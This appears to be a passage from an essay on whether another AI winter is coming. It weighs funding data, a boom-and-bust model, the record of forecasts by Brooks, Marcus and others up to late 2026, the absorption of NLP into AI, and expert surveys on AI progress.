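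Individual kinds of AI therefore often have winters by the funding standard that some forecasters use for AI as a whole. Funding fell by 86 per cent for office automation after 2021, by 67 per cent for computer vision after 2020, and by 75 per cent for medical AI after 2021. Yet total private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013. (The 49 per cent fall in 2015 that *The prospect of an AI winter* mentions was in corporate investment, which is a different series.) When investors stopped funding one kind of AI, they usually moved to another. Funding for some kinds later recovered. In 2025 dollars, self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

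Beating counts only one true winter, in the late 1980s, when both money and people left the field. Attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. That year Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy. Beating compares AI since then to a portfolio, in which individual investments often fail but the whole rarely does.

The comparison fits the years up to about 2021, when money was spread over many kinds of AI. It is less reassuring now, because a portfolio with most of its money in one investment gives little protection. In Beating's data, companies that build the most advanced general models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, while self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised about $43 billion. If investors took half their money out of the general models, those three fields would have to raise more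 than four times as much as they do now to absorb it.

The dataset's detailed funding figures also come almost entirely from years when AI as a whole was growing, so they show how investors react when one part of a growing field disappoints, but not how they react when the growth stops. The same limit applies to Beating's "temperature index", which combines five measures, including the time between funding rounds and AI's share of American venture capital. It rates 2026 as by far the hottest of eleven years, but none of those years was followed by a general bust, so the index cannot show how high a reading would have to be to signal one.

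### A model of boom and bust

A mathematical model can show how a bust might happen without needing a large sample. *Toward a new AI winter?*, by Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti, starts with a single product and follows its supply *x*, the demand for it *y* and the investment in it *z*. Their rates of change are:

- supply: *bz* − *dx*
- demand: *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
- investment: *αxy* − *cz*

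Investment adds to supply, which wears out at rate *d*. Demand grows towards a limit *u*, the size of the market, and falls as supply satisfies it. Satisfied demand, *αxy*, attracts new investment, which otherwise fades at rate *c*. The important number is *α*, which measures how readily supply meets demand and draws in more money.

With the values that Roman and Bertolotti chose, the product dies out if *α* is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down. Above that, investors keep overshooting demand, and booms and busts repeat without any outside shock.

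The full model links ten technologies, each to five others on average. A technology's market now grows when there is demand for related ones, at a speed that depends on a diffusion rate *σ*. This makes booms and busts start much more easily. Even at *α* = 0.001, raising *σ* from 0.001 to 0.005 turns a steady market into one with irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapses to zero. A network in which a few technologies have most of the links becomes unstable sooner, which supports the worry about concentration.

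None of this yields a probability, because Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not fit them to AI. Nobody knows whether the real value of *α* is above or below the threshold. Their main comparison with real booms and busts uses 6.1 million trades in NFTs, digital tokens that people bought as collectibles, and rests on the similar shape of the curves. NFTs are a doubtful stand-in for AI, because few buyers needed them for their work. Roman and Bertolotti call a new winter plausible but not inevitable.

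Their advice is also harder to apply than it sounds. They recommend open standards and more sharing between technologies, but in the full model faster diffusion is one cause of busts. They answer that sharing helps if it spreads the links more evenly. That may be right, but a policymaker would have to know which effect was larger.

### Share prices and research

Almost all of these samples measure what happened to investors. Gildea, Goldfarb and Kirsch, and the financial economists who counted industries and national markets, looked at share prices, while Beating mostly looked at funding. A forecaster who takes Gildea's 75 per cent as the chance of an AI winter is using a figure about share prices to answer a different question.

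A crash in share prices need not lead to a winter in research, and nobody has measured how often it does. If one crash in five led to a lasting fall in research funding, a 75 per cent chance of a crash would mean a 15 per cent chance of a winter by that route; if one in two did, the chance would be 38 per cent. Even if funding fell, progress might continue, as it did in much of AI after 1987.

A technology can keep spreading after its investors lose money. Railway investors lost heavily in the panic of 1873, yet the length of American track more than doubled by 1890. Similarly, in Roman and Bertolotti's model, the size of a technology's market can by design stall but never shrink, even when demand and investment crash.

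Data on people would come closer to measuring research. Beating found that 22 per cent of the founders of Chinese companies building large language models came from companies in an earlier wave of AI, most often computer vision. Investors in computer vision did badly, and SenseTime, the leading Chinese company in the field, fell 83 per cent from its peak market value. But some of the engineers whose training they had funded went on to build language models. In the United States, only 8.5 per cent of the founders of the leading model companies came from an earlier wave, and most of the others came from large technology companies or other laboratories building the same kind of model. A bust in the United States would hit the employers that now train most future founders.

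## How the expectation has fared from 2023 to December 2026

Researchers have kept telling each other about the AI winters since ChatGPT came out. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) advises language researchers on talking to journalists and includes a part headed "Remembering AI Winters". Shomir Wilson, of Pennsylvania State University, warns that funding will disappear suddenly and unpredictably if public interest in AI collapses. He wants researchers to promise less and to remind people of older successes, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books.

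Wilson's history has the usual faults. He follows Hendler in using Lighthill's British report to explain cuts in American funding, and repeats the claim that Schank and Minsky spoke of a winter in the 1970s. But he is more careful than most about the forecast. He writes that the conditions Hendler blamed for the 1980s bust take judgement to assess, so it is hard to say whether they exist now. He also admits that one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. A researcher who exaggerates may therefore get a grant while the whole field shares the risk.

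In October 2025, the Fortune article *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) advised readers on how to survive a "cold snap", for example by tying AI projects to measurable results. One consultant in the article insisted it was early spring. An analyst at the research firm Forrester said corporate customers were lowering their expectations but not pulling back.

### Three forecasts and what followed

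Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has worked in AI since 1976, so he lived through the bust of the 1980s. On 1 January 2024, Brooks (2024) warned that there "may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner. His main reason was that large language models were following a hype cycle that AI had been through repeatedly in more than sixty years, so his forecast rested almost entirely on the pattern of past cycles.

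Brooks usually forecasts more carefully than he did in his remark about an AI winter, which had no date and was not in his tables of predictions. Since 2018 he has published dated predictions and scored them every January, and he correctly predicted that AI's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) printed the winter remark in full, including the word "may". IFLScience's headline, *The AI Winter Is Coming in 2024, a Top Scientist Predicts*, left out "may" and added a year.

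No winter came in 2024. Private investment in AI, which had fallen between 2021 and 2023, recovered and reached a new high in 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed five predictions for the decade to 2036, none of which was a winter. He still thought language models needed a lot of machinery around them to stop them from making things up, but he acknowledged real progress in coding assistants.

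In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued from revenue instead of history. He pointed out that investors were valuing AI companies as if their markets would be worth trillions, while actual revenue from generative AI was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. In *First sign of GenAI Winter?* (June 2024), he asked whether a drop in seed funding, the first money that start-ups raise, was the first sign of a winter. By about August 2024, when he wrote *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, he had moved from thinking that a collapse could well happen to feeling that it would happen "very soon".

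More than two years later, on 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026) conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but wrote that the end might finally be near. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 per cent, Oracle's 35 per cent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54 per cent. He also feared that Nvidia would stop financing its own customers after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He wrote that Anthropic had hoped to go public at a value of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion.

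Anthropic went public six days later at a valuation of almost exactly $1.5 trillion, judging by the Associated Press's figures for its first day of trading. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. By 4 December, according to Fortune, Anthropic's shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price, which made the company worth roughly $2.2 trillion. A few weeks of share prices are too little to judge whether Marcus is right this time, but they show how quickly the evidence for an imminent collapse can change.

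Marcus was right to warn that AI companies would use similar methods, compete on price and struggle to make a profit, but he misjudged how long investors would wait. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic.

*The prospect of an AI winter* has the opposite record. Its 5 per cent chance of a winter by 2030 looks sensible so far, but it also expected ChatGPT and many similar products to be profitable by early 2025 at the latest. That may be true in a narrow sense, since a model can earn more than it costs to run while its maker loses money on training the next one. Still, both forecasts assumed that investors would soon want profits, but the boom continued without them.

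The third forecast, made by William Eden in early 2023, was about the technology rather than investors' patience. Eden expected the computing power available for AI to grow by no more than another hundredfold, and thought that without a major change, such as a new architecture, the whole approach looked "played out".

### Technical progress

Eden was wrong, as was anyone else who expected AI progress to have stalled by now. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where the combinatorial explosion had stopped the theorem provers of the 1960s.

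One of the new results is itself about a calculation whose number of steps explodes as the problem grows. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, each made by multiplying one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The sum includes every possible choice, and a table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of them. The *determinant* is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added, and a long-known shortcut finds it in a few thousand steps. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. This result, known as VP ≠ VNP, had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in *I've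 been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and both have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

In November there was also an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The year before, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year over fifteen years.

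Proofs show what AI can do at its best. A broader measure is *pretraining loss*, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard formulas relating loss to computing power and data would have suggested a slowdown.

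Some experts were still describing a slowdown that month. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a long-running Stanford study which concluded that scaling was hitting its limits and that AI was "not yet paying its way". Both conclusions could be true even if progress is accelerating, because companies may be finding better methods instead of just building larger models. But a forecast that disappointing technology will cause a winter depends on progress slowing, whatever its source, and progress has sped up.

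### Money

Funding has not fallen either. The companies that build general models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, by Beating's count, excluding spending on data centres. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion, more than three-quarters of what private investors put into all AI companies in 2023. Goldman cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI would pass $2 trillion in 2026, but that figure mostly measures what customers buy, including phones and computers with AI built in, so it is a poor guide to what investors are prepared to risk.

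A large fall in investment remains possible. In October 2026 Gartner warned that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their construction and borrowing costs and earn a 12 per cent return (Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*).

*European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) described another warning, from an analysis by the bank's economists. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that an index built from 170 years of articles in *The Economist* put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 per cent in September. Ma, however, lists a series of alarms since 2022, including the shock over the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025, and notes that share prices eventually recovered and set new records.

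How bad a fall in investment would be depends on where it starts. If private investment in AI halved from its 2025 level, it would meet the definition of a winter in *The prospect of an AI winter*. But the remaining $172 billion would be more than in 2021, the peak of the previous rise, and far more than the field had in 1990. The fall could still do a lot of damage, because costs have risen along with funding. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models alone cost $10 billion to develop.

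### Jobs and the name

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI research jobs that covers these years. The nearest figure is for junior hiring at large technology companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey in late 2025, reports that people with no more than a year's experience make up 7 per cent of new recruits at the top 15 companies, down from 15 per cent in both 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7 per cent until 2040.

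This is a share of all hiring, so the number of research jobs may well have grown. But it suggests that a new graduate can have trouble finding work during a boom. Some of the experts blamed AI, which companies can use in place of junior employees, and others blamed the wider economy. If AI is the cause, jobs could become scarcer because the technology works, which is the opposite of what happened in the 1980s.

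There is no good recent count of how often people use the name "AI" either, but there is little doubt that its use has grown. Brooks wrote that 2023 was the first year he had heard politicians around the world say "artificial intelligence". The linguist Thomas McCoy told Quanta Magazine that academics on the edges of the subject now get called AI researchers whether they like it or not.

### How language research became AI

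McCoy was one of 19 current and former language researchers Quanta interviewed for an oral history in April 2025. Their accounts are anecdotes from people the magazine chose, but they are the best evidence on what happened to the field the 2022 survey had asked about.

For many researchers in natural language processing, the trouble began before ChatGPT. Their field had consisted of separate tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and they built and tested systems for each. In 2020 Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years.

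ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a week before one of the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembered someone there asking, "Is this going to be the last NLP conference?" A few days later, Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, learned that the company had dismissed some of its research team and that the rest would have to build large models or train them to follow instructions. Some doctoral students formed support groups, although Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student himself, knew of nobody who quit.

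A year later the same conference was busier than ever. Dugan thought there were more people than good research ideas, and that it "had stopped feeling like NLP, and more like AI". Rajani's experience with language models helped her raise money for a start-up. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, said the field now had "all the money in the world" behind it.

Two of the people who ran the 2022 survey had also moved on. Julian Michael, its first author, was leading a safety laboratory at Scale AI and called himself an AI alignment researcher. He thought language processing would become irrelevant if it didn't adapt, and that this had already happened to some extent. His co-author Sam Bowman was at Anthropic.

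A field can therefore lose its separate funding and jobs while its subject flourishes. Suppose a university advertised ten posts in language processing in 2022, and in 2026 it advertises four in language processing and eleven in AI, all fifteen for work on language. A count of job titles would show a 60 per cent fall, even though the number of posts for work on language had risen by 50 per cent. In the 1990s, researchers dropped the name "AI" because it put sponsors off, whereas language researchers have been adopting it because it attracts money. A count based on names would look much the same in both cases.

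But some of the changes went beyond relabelling. McCoy said that ChatGPT had ended entire types of research, at least for academics. Beltagy compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, since advancing the field now requires huge, expensive machines that few universities can afford. A professor who had spent twenty years on one of the abandoned tasks and could not pay for that much computing might reasonably feel that an AI winter had begun.

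### The survey's own test

In 2022, 30 per cent of the language researchers who took a side expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, and 62 per cent expected one within thirty. These windows run to 2032 and 2052, so neither forecast has failed. At the rate of two winters in the 66 years to 2022, the chance of a new one in the five and a half years left in the ten-year window is about 15 per cent, or 8 per cent if there was only one winter in those 66 years.

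It may be impossible to say in 2032 whether the forecast came true. Michael and colleagues' definition requires both funding and job opportunities in "NLP R&D" to halve, and nobody seems to keep totals for either. The field has never been richer if building large language models counts as NLP, but otherwise funding and jobs may already have halved, at least in some of the older specialities.

Some of the possible reasons for expecting a winter have held up better than others. Innovation has not stalled, but a few rich companies have partly monopolised progress, and NLP has partly merged with the rest of AI. These changes have made the field less distinct and less open to universities without making it poor. A respondent who expected a winter because the field would merge into AI forecast better than one who expected the methods to fail, although both gave the same answer in the survey.

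### What experts expect now

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed members of the public and a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and *superforecasters*, who have strong records of predicting many kinds of events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert.

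| Group | Expected impact, 2025 survey | Expected impact, 2026 survey | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI manages eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 3 hours | 2037 |

The first two columns of figures are averages, and the experts and superforecasters in them answered both surveys. The last two columns are medians.

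Expectations have risen modestly. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point. Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts did, perhaps because they had started lower. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a separate group of forecasters also came to expect AI that could replace a company's programmers slightly sooner than before.

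The panel's short-term forecasts have tended to be too low. When the 2026 survey opened, AI could complete tasks of up to an hour and a half at the 80 per cent standard. Before it closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, nearly the level that experts expected by the end of the year. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after that survey closed, about five years early, though the test had only 15 problems, of which it solved five.

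Higher expectations of the technology do not rule out a bust. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Some of the panel saw the rush to build them as a bubble, while others thought better AI would bring in the revenue to pay for them.
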